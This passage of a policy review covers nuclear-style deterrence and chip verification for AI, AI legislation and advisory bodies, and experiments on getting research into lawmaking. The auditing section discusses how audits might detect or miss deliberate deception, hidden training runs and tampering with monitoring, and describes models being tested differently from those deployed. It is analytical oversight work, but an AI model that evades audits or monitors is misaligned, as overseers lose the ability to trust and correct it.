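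In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised the problem of attribution, which is that a country might not know who had sabotaged its project and so could not respond as it would to a missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this doesn't matter, since a failed training run is a setback whoever caused it. They are right about the damage, but they also want rivals to use small acts of sabotage to signal growing alarm. That signal won't get through if engineers mistake the sabotage for a fault, and it will mislead a government that blames the wrong country.

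The threat must also be credible, and the critics dispute what sabotage can achieve. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the two countries repeatedly sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. One of the three RAND critics later wrote, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the threat was not believable unless a country used nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that a powerful country could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years.

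Both sides may be right, because a delay of a few months matters only if it changes what the racing country chooses to do. A rough calculation shows how much the threat has to achieve. Let V be the value a government places on getting superintelligence first, C the cost of its project, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and S any further damage that successful sabotage does outside the project. If giving up costs nothing, the government will race when

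(1 − q)V > C + qS

Suppose the prize is worth 100 times the project's cost. If sabotage damages only the project, it must succeed more than 99% of the time to make racing a bad bet. If it also does damage worth as much as the prize, it needs to succeed only about half the time, but damage on that scale means attacking things other than AI, which is much closer to war. Giving up would also hurt a government that expected its rival to carry on, so the required success rate is probably higher. Rehman and colleagues similarly argued that a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

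The calculation leaves out caution. Abecassis acknowledged that a government might refuse to risk billions on a project that would probably fail, even if the average return looked good. Hendrycks and Khoja added that sabotage could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

Under MAD, neither side needs to strike first because it can always strike back, which is why the survival of the Minuteman silos mattered so much. MAIM is almost the opposite, since each country must leave its AI projects exposed so that others can disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that MAIM relies on attacking early, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate. A country that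 saw a rival protecting its data centres would also have reason to attack before it lost the chance. It would have to guess the purpose of the new security, because the same locks and guards protect a data centre against both saboteurs and thieves, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that companies protect their models from theft.

The argument changed what both sides proposed. The 2025 reply gives more weight to inspections and continuing talks between governments, and presents sabotage as a way to bring those about. Abecassis suggested drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of advanced chips, where governments could see more. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and the RAND critic Karl Mueller, draws on what steadied the Cold War rivalry. It instead proposes making America's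 AI industry resilient, so that a rival's success or an attack would be less disastrous. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to survive it and still be able to respond, the feature MAIM lacks. The rideout strategy would not help against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

### Counting chips

Proposals to verify limits on AI computing borrow from nuclear accounting. A treaty might require countries to declare large AI training runs, or forbid runs above a certain size, and inspectors would check how many chips operators had and how they used them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that AI's verification problems could become as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have solved, but only with preparation. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without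 exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up an inspection system early, even if incomplete, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly when they chose to.

The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is strong in some ways. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and counting them is easier than weighing plutonium. But an inspector learns much less from finding that someone has chips than from finding that they have plutonium.

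| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | A finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors measure the stock? | Yes, with some error | Yes, by counting | No, because copying is free |
| Does a theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What gives it away? | Distinctive particles | Buildings, heat and power use | Often nothing |
| Does having it suggest a weapon? | Often | No, it depends on the program running | It depends on what the model can do |

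A chip can run a weather forecast one day and help train a dangerous model the next, so a count of chips has to be paired with records of their use. Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days, so a monthly inspection could miss the whole run. Hiding a small share of a large stock can also matter, as it does in the plutonium plant. If a country with a million chips hid 1% of them, those 10,000 could finish the same run in about four months.

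The limit would also need regular revision. OpenAI's leaders noted in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs stays much the same. Abecassis adds that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training run, which a rule about training alone would miss.

Inspectors also have to verify compliance without learning secrets the treaty doesn't require them to know. Nuclear researchers have built prototype instruments that measure the contents of a sealed container and show only whether it passes, so the inspector never sees the warhead's design. Some proposals for AI would use cryptographic hardware to confirm how a chip had been used without revealing how a company trains its models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that such methods would remove the difficulty, because better checks can make other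 problems worse. More access exposes more secrets, but limiting it leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more access. Better tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating, but they would also let a rival infer more about matters outside the treaty.

Daley's example from nuclear history is a disagreement in early 1963 about how many inspections a complete test ban should allow. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. As with the detection threshold in 1958, the choice depended on how much doubt each government would accept, and seismologists could not settle it.

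Daley applies this to a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare all their large training runs. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with lists of who owns the chips, and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Each country would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own. Daley admits that this works only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expects to win outright gains nothing by warning its rival, and better inspection methods can't change that. The RAND study that Hatz discusses reached a similar conclusion from the history of the NPT.

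Inspection powers can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no country had ever done so, according to a source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Perhaps the threat of inspection was enough to discourage cheating, or perhaps governments feared the consequences of making a public accusation. Anyone designing an AI treaty that relies on surprise inspections would need to know which explanation is right.

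The newest proposals come from more mixed groups than the early ones did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all at MIRI, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a central part. Like the Baruch Plan, it would have to convince countries outside the leading group that it was not a way to keep them behind. The many institutions behind *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) include both MIRI and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which republished Stewart's 2023 objections. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whose 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They describe ways to check claims through oversight, mathematical proof and computing infrastructure, and say that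 these vary in maturity.

Jeffrey Ding, one of the 12, had earlier studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, he found that sharing more complex technology required more trust between the countries, because explaining it risked revealing sensitive information. Countries may therefore be able to agree on simple measures, such as a shared format for incident reports, long before they can work together on chips.

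### What the borrowers and the specialists learned

OpenAI's 2023 plan has one sentence about tracking computing and energy, and nothing about what the agency it proposes would do if a powerful country refused to admit it. Wasil's cases fill that gap, and later designs give more attention to secrets and consent. Abecassis, working at an AI organisation, used a RAND strategist's conditions to find faults in an AI proposal, and the strategist found some of the same faults. This is a good example of borrowing a method from another field without assuming its conclusions carry over.

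Nuclear specialists had to learn that AI was more tangible than it had seemed in 2023. Understanding this requires knowing how engineers train models, which a uranium expert had no reason to know. Nuclear specialists also had to consider the danger from a project that nobody intended as a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would fear a country that let AI systems design their successors, because it might lose control of the result. Deterrence theory can help discourage a government from taking that risk, but it offers little help with a government that doesn't see the risk.

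Some specialists now accept that the nuclear model fits AI badly but still want to take part in the discussion. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* takes this position. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write about the risks of advanced AI from a disarmament centre in Vienna. Lackner is a fellow there and a former senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. That is plausible, but her review covered works that drew lessons for AI from a nuclear case, so it probably included few people who had tried the comparison and given up on it.

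Shih and colleagues say that practical arrangements will need testing with public authorities and people in the industry. The first tests could follow the example of the trial inspections that chemical companies ran in their own plants. Data centre operators could let a friendly team examine their logs and see what it could work out about customers' models, before a treaty obliged them to admit a team from a rival country.

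## How do AI policy bodies combine different kinds of knowledge?

The Chinese and Western researchers who co-wrote a paper on verification in November 2026 only had to agree on its contents. A body that advises a government, or drafts rules for one, also has to decide whom to include, what to ask them, and what to do when they disagree. Five such bodies have made these decisions differently.

| Body | Who took part | What it had to produce | Who settled disagreements |
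|---|---|---|---|
| California's working group on the most capable AI models, 2024–25 | Three senior academics and policy figures, with a team of researchers | Principles for state policy | The three leaders |
| The EU's code of practice, 2024–25 | Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others | Detailed ways to comply with the AI Act | Independent chairs, then the Commission |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 96 experts, including a panel nominated largely by 30 countries | A summary of the evidence | The chair and writers, who could leave a question open |
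| US AI Safety Institute Consortium, from 2024 | More than 200 organisations | Guidelines for measuring and testing AI | A government standards agency |
| Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995 | Permanent staff and outside panels | Studies that Congress asked for | Staff wrote the studies, and a board of legislators chose the topics |

### Two California bills

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported the California bill SB 1047 and LeCun opposed it, so a legislator could not have decided how to vote just by trusting prizewinners.

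The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths and similar disasters, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Supporters thought that models might soon help people build weapons, and that testing for this was a modest demand on the richest developers. Opponents, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, replied that developers cannot foresee what others will do with a model, especially one that anyone can download and modify. They expected legal liability to discourage companies from releasing models openly. How companies respond to legal risk is a question for economists and lawyers.

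People on both sides had potential conflicts of interest. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation's campaign arm co-sponsored the bill, had a stake in a company that might have sold safety testing. After critics pointed this out, he announced that he would give up the stake.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom asked Li to help lead a working group on what to do instead. The other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

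The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and a final report in June. Appointing a prominent opponent of the bill might have decided the group's conclusions in advance, but the report recommended several things the bill's supporters had wanted and did not argue for or against any particular bill. That put the group closer to Pielke's honest broker than either camp had been in 2024. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

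| Working group's point | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers should tell the public more about their safety practices | The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and every covered developer a report on each new model |
| Someone should collect reports of serious incidents | Developers must report them to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents |
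| Outsiders should test models, with legal protection for doing so | Developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any, and independent testers get no protection |
| Computing power alone is a poor way to choose who is covered | The threshold is still 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million |

The group's influence was probably smaller than it appears from the table, because SB 1047 had already included incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener left the shutdown requirement, the general duty of reasonable care and the annual audits out of the second bill, and these omissions are the clearer difference between the two. An early version of SB 53 would have brought audits back in 2030, but the legislature removed them. The law therefore followed the group least on outside testing,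 which would have cost companies more than most of the group's other suggestions.

The law also did not address the reason Newsom gave for the veto, since it still does not cover small, specialised models that are dangerous. The working group seems to have helped mainly by giving both camps a list of measures they could accept. That is useful, but it is not the same as working out which models are dangerous.

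### A thousand participants in Brussels

The AI Act gives few details of how companies should assess and reduce systemic risks, so a *code of practice* supplies them. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show the Commission that they comply with the Act.

In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI to nearly 1,000 participants. It divided them into four groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, wrote the text. Participants commented on three drafts but did not vote on them. The final version came out in July 2025, two months late.

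Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected that model companies had their own workshops with the chairs. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the drafts neglected threats to reliable information. Other campaigners protested when the third draft made it optional for companies to consider the risk of large-scale discrimination, but still required them to consider biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

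Some companies also had complaints. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Dislike from both sides doesn't show that a text is about right, because the complaints may concern different things. Meta's complaint was about law, and a court could settle it. The complaint about discrimination was partly legal, since the Act defines systemic risk, but it also concerned which harms matter most, and the chairs had no special authority on that. The complaint about workshops was about procedure. There was good reason to meet the companies, since they know things about their models that nobody else does. The AI Office could keep the benefit of such meetings and reduce suspicion by publishing what each company asked for and how the chairs replied.

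The code requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test them (Fortune, 2026). California's law has no such requirement.

### Recording disagreement

A summary of evidence can report disagreements that a code of practice has to resolve. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio led the writing. Its January 2025 edition described three views on whether people might lose control of AI: that this is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is unlikely but so serious that it deserves attention. This shows lawmakers that a witness who calls the question settled is wrong. However, the report doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so three experts or 60 might hold a view that it attributes to "some".

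The writers could also use work that had not been peer-reviewed. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, they judged sources by originality, impact and how openly each described its methods and limits. This makes sense in a fast-moving field, but it means readers rely heavily on the writers' judgement.

A *Policy Delphi* is a multi-round survey that tries to map disagreement instead of removing it. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to take part in one for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), and 29 replied to at least one of the two rounds. Respondents rated how desirable and how likely each policy was, and explained their answers. They thought some of the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens a bigger role, were among the less likely. They also broadly agreed that whether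 Europe's rules last will depend more on enforcement than on technical details.

Separating what people want from what they expect is an advantage, because experts often mix the two. But only two of the 22 people who answered the first round worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues counted a statement as having high consensus if more than 80% gave similar answers, so a statement that both industry respondents rejected and everyone else accepted would still have qualified, with 91%. They warn readers about the low number from industry, and anyone quoting the consensus should do the same.

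### Should a conference decide what AI researchers agree on?

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, argues that AI policy has many ways to produce evidence, a few to summarise it, and none to establish what scientists agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, take on that last task. He suggests starting with inexpensive experiments: a standing working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys before and after.

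One model for AI policy bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks authors to balance subjects, regions and institutions. The authors discuss a question until they reach a reasoned agreement, without voting. If they can't agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

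Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers, and that he has chosen questions that depend mainly on science, such as which tests of a model to trust. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For instance, the International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks, although experts disagreed about how much it adds.

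He also accepts that the conference depends on AI companies for much of its funding, and thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Those rules now deal mostly with reviewers who know an author. A company that could face expensive tests has a larger conflict of interest than such a reviewer, and hundreds of its employees may attend the conference.

Another difficulty that he acknowledges is that the search for consensus can hide extreme possibilities. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and two put it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is

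(8 × 0.1% + 2 × 10%) / 10 ≈ 2.1%

A government that would act at a 1% risk would act on one of the two numbers but not the other. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, as Bommasani notes, so this would come up often.

A more basic problem is who takes part. Bommasani considers the process legitimate if the participants are scientists and scientists can easily join. One of his two example questions is which evaluations policymakers should rely on, and he suggests that the process might reveal that there is no good biosecurity test. Judging a biosecurity test also requires virologists, who rarely attend NeurIPS, and the conference would need a way to stop thousands of AI researchers from outvoting them in a survey.

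The United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI after Bommasani wrote the paper. AI policy bodies often share some of the same experts. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, a vice-chair for the EU code and a contributor to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led that report, chaired the code's group on technical safeguards and publicly supported SB 1047. Both are excellent choices, and their presence probably spread good ideas. But because of this overlap, a lawmaker who finds the same recommendation in three documents should not treat it as three independent endorsements.

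### Advice inside government

In February 2024 the US Department of Commerce announced a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST said the consortium had more than 200 members, made up of AI developers and users, universities, researchers and civil society organisations. According to NIST, any organisation interested in AI safety could join if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Members included the National Fair Housing Alliance, the New York Public Library, Nvidia and the weapons manufacturer Northrop Grumman (NIST, 2024).

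Being on the list did not give a member much say over the work. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society attended the first workshop in November 2023, when NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for civil society's concerns to be part of every group's work, because discrimination can appear in any kind of test. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro says this did not happen and the proposed group became one on safety and security.

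In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main contact in government. The institute's consortium continued, and by then it had more than 280 member organisations. Oduro doubted that the consortium could still work as a partnership.

This is one participant's account, and NIST may have had other reasons for the change. Still, the agency set the groups' topics, so outsiders could contribute only to questions it had already chosen. In September 2024, after the working groups had been running for months, the institute's leaders heard from academics and civil society at a separate event, described in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

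The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative starts with the questions officials have. It connects more than 500 researchers, practitioners and officials from federal, state and local government. Members learn from one another, and staff find experts for officials who need them, according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*. The collaborative is a *boundary organisation*, a body that works between researchers and policymakers and answers to both.

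Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, studied both bodies. They conclude that influence depends on building relationships, and that translating findings into plain language for officials, as researchers are often urged to do, is not enough. This fits Collins and Evans's view that people learn another group's knowledge through long conversation. But three of the study's four researchers worked at Data & Society, which supports the Collaborative, so someone outside needs to check their conclusion.

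An official who calls a trusted contact gets a quick answer from somebody who understands the job, but may never hear from experts the contact dislikes. A matchmaker could reduce this problem by suggesting two experts who disagree.

Congress once had its own boundary organisation, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and which started work two years later. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which studies to approve. Staff then ran each study with a panel of outside specialists and interested groups. The reports set out options and their likely effects without choosing one. One of the office's studies, from 1988, questioned whether missile defence software would work the first time.

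The new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it rebuilt because lawmakers need a source of information on technology other than the industry. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ about 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

Moran calls the old office a "resounding success", but it had critics even before 1995. Its studies often took more than a year and could arrive after the vote they were meant to inform. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has done some of the same work. Delays would be a bigger problem with AI, because models' advice to novices in the laboratory improved greatly within a year.

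The best argument for reviving the office is that staff who answered to both parties could help an aide turn a vague brief into a question before a study begins, and say which kinds of specialist could answer it. A lobbyist will also do this, but will choose a question that suits the client.

### Who pays the adviser?

Congressional offices also get help from *fellows*, specialists who work there for about a year while an outside organisation pays them. Two Politico reports in late 2023 made similar accusations against opposite targets.

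The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy. The foundation, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Critics said that its money was drawing lawmakers' attention towards extinction and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the resulting rules could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Horizon and the foundation replied that the donor did not choose the fellows or the offices they went to.

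The second report was about AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for the fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would go easy on companies they might later want to work for. The association gave much the same reply, that the companies had no say in choosing the fellows.

Both replies are relevant, because a donor who picked the fellows would be a serious problem. But a donor can influence advice without picking anyone. Choosing to fund AI safety fellows instead of, say, competition economists changes which subjects a busy office understands. Applicants also tend to care about the subject already. All this can happen without any fellow changing their mind or acting in bad faith, whether the money comes from a company or a foundation.

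The organisation that selects the fellows also has a great deal of discretion. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a fellowship in AI safety policy. With that many applicants, selectors could assemble a capable group with almost any mix of opinions. They could publish how they choose and whether they look for people who disagree with the funder.

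Neither accusation included evidence that a fellow had changed a bill. To test whether fellows have this effect, researchers could compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one, much as trials of outreach to legislators do. Until then, offices should treat fellows like any other advisers, which means knowing who pays them and not getting all their advice on a subject from people with the same funder.

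### Hiring an auditor by New Year's Eve

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

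The auditors will arrive a month before the standards, which is awkward because auditors normally compare what a company does with a standard. They also have no set deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and used to run the agency that regulates America's stock markets. He should know what a good financial audit looks like, but companies have had much longer to work that out than to work out what a good AI audit looks like.

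AI auditing is unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 review of audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it covered did not specify who the auditor should be, and about two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. In American aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete specified training in a quality standard.

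The knowledge an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels.

| Level | Rough length and cost | What auditors could detect | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides |
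| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

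Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of highly capable models and, soon, the second level for the most advanced. The third and fourth were not yet technically possible when they wrote in January 2026. The cost figures are rough guesses, but even the second level would be a minor expense for any of the six companies. Finding people who can do the work is much harder than paying for it.

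Auditing an AI company would cover several risks that need different experts. Deliberate misuse needs people who understand weapons and hacking, unintended model behaviour needs people who study how models behave, theft of models or data needs security engineers, and social effects such as addiction to AI need psychologists. Somebody also has to interview staff and read meeting minutes to see whether the company follows its own rules. No individual can do all this, and few organisations can. SecureBio, for example, tests models' knowledge of biology very well, but that doesn't qualify it to inspect a company's network.

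Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the result. The lead auditor needs interactional expertise in each field, enough to notice when a biologist has assumed something about the safeguards that a security engineer knows to be false. Without that expertise, the lead auditor can compile the specialists' reports but can't resolve conflicts between them.

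Auditors also need skills that most AI researchers have never had to learn. Suppose that one in 50 of a company's safety decisions broke its own rules, and an auditor examined 50 decisions chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

Checking 100 decisions would raise it to 87%. If the company chose which decisions to show, neither number would be reliable. Financial auditors learn to insist on picking the sample themselves, but a virologist or a machine learning engineer may not think to ask to do so.

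Companies might also behave differently when watched. In a conversation about the weaknesses of SB 53 and other laws, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles cut their emissions only during official tests. An auditor has to know how to run tests that the company cannot observe, and how to check that the tested model is the one customers use.

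People who understand the most capable models often have conflicts of interest, because many of them learned about the models by working for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor, and at the third level they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. These rules would make auditors more independent, but qualified auditors would become even scarcer. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns about another conflict of interest, in which a firm audits a company that also pays it for advice.

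The people who propose audits have interests too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs a new institute that promotes independent audits. The Decoder reports that its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could benefit if audits became common. The paper's many contributors include two people from that business and staff from organisations that already evaluate models. Brundage says that the company employees know what goes on inside and want more accountability. That may well be true, but their donations would still matter if the institute later had to judge their employers. The paper states that its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, so a reader can't tell who disagreed with what.

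The companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. That is correct, because an auditor who visits for three weeks cannot make a product safe. But a company that wanted to keep the auditor's role small would say the same thing. Meeting the accord's deadline doesn't show whether the six companies want that, because a company could have met it by hiring a single small firm on 31 December, giving it limited access and setting no date for a report.

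## Which skills and arrangements have been shown to improve decisions?

California's working group, the fellows in Congress and the auditors whom six companies have promised to hire are all based on the belief that bringing the right people together leads to better decisions. This is hard to check because an office that asks for a fellow probably cares about research already, so comparing it with an office that never asked shows little. The best evidence comes from experiments that chose at random who would get the help, but there are only a few, and most concern subjects other than AI. Each measured at most one of the four outcomes that matter here (accurate predictions, use of evidence in law, agreements that last, and acceptance by those affected), and several measured something that only resembles one.

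### Matching researchers with legislators

A team at Pennsylvania State University developed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects congressional offices with researchers. A staff member meets aides to ask what they are working on and what they need to know. The programme then picks suitable researchers from a network it has trained, including in the rules on lobbying, and arranges a meeting. The aides may go on to ask for a fact sheet, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill.

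Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested the programme in the 2019–2021 Congress. They randomly assigned 96 offices to receive either the matchmaking or only publicly available research material. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the programme or ordinary training in dealing with policymakers. The study covered child and family policy and measured the use of evidence in law, or at least in bills.

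Over six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. The matched group had 23% more offices that introduced at least one bill with research language. Matched offices were no more likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed the content of the bills but not the subjects the offices worked on. About 65% of all the offices introduced a bill with research language, so if the groups were equal in size, the gap was only six to eleven offices, depending on whether the 23% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

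The team also asked staff how much they valued research for three purposes. Staff in matched offices put 7% more value on research as a way of understanding an issue. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they valued research for deciding what a policy should contain, or for arguing about a proposal that already exists. Even the 7% is shaky. The chance of a gap that size arising by luck was 4%, just inside the usual 5% limit, but the team made three such comparisons. If the programme had no effect on any of them, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

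1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 14%

Research language does not make a bill a better law. The coders counted any bill that referred to evidence, summarised studies or called for new ones, even if it cited a weak study or cited a good study in support of a provision the study had not tested. In a similar trial on AI, a bill citing the 2025 laboratory trial as proof that chatbots are harmless would score as well as one noting how few novices had taken part. Most bills also never become law.

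*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by two of the trial's designers, reports that federal bills on behavioural health that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to be enacted as those that did not. But legislators with large staffs and senior committee posts can more easily find research to cite and get a bill passed, so the citations themselves may have had no effect.

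Other evidence about the programme is encouraging but limited. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) mentions an independent study in which offices said they valued the meetings and planned to keep in touch with the researchers. It also reports that about 30 researchers in an early pilot spent roughly 288 hours answering requests, or ten hours each, which many academics could spare. In the main trial, researchers in the programme kept up their contact with policymakers, while contact declined over the months among those outside it. That may be the most useful result for AI, where few specialists go into government. However, the people who designed the programme also ran the trial. Texas has adopted a version, but *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was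 adapted and what researchers knew at the start, and gives no results on laws.

The matchmaker's opening question would suit congressional aides who have been told only to do something about AI. The later steps might work less well for AI, because child policy researchers can draw on decades of trials, while a good answer about AI models can be out of date before a bill reaches committee.

### Sending research to officials

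Matchmaking takes a lot of staff time, so the Pennsylvania team also tested a method that takes less. During the first year of the pandemic, they emailed short research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and sent nothing to 1,016 others, chosen at random. Each legislator could receive up to 75 emails, signed by a researcher who would answer questions. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recipients published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 containing research language than the legislators who were sent nothing.

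In absolute terms the effect was tiny. Legislators who got the emails averaged 1.59 such posts in 16 months, compared with 1.36 for those who didn't, so the team had to email about four legislators for a year to get one extra post. The team found the posts by searching for around 200 phrases, such as "data shows", and did not check whether the claims that followed were true. The paper's abstract reports that recipients published 31% fewer posts about producing new research, but the ratio of 0.31 in the results means 69% fewer. Perhaps people who receive a research summary every week feel that enough research exists.

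Trials of briefings on particular bills come closer to studying real decisions. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which state legislators would receive research on proposals before them. Scott and colleagues cite a trial in which a nonpartisan technical briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill. That is a large effect, but it shows only that the briefing was persuasive. Good information should turn legislators against some bills, so a trial of whether briefings improve judgement would have to include some bad bills.

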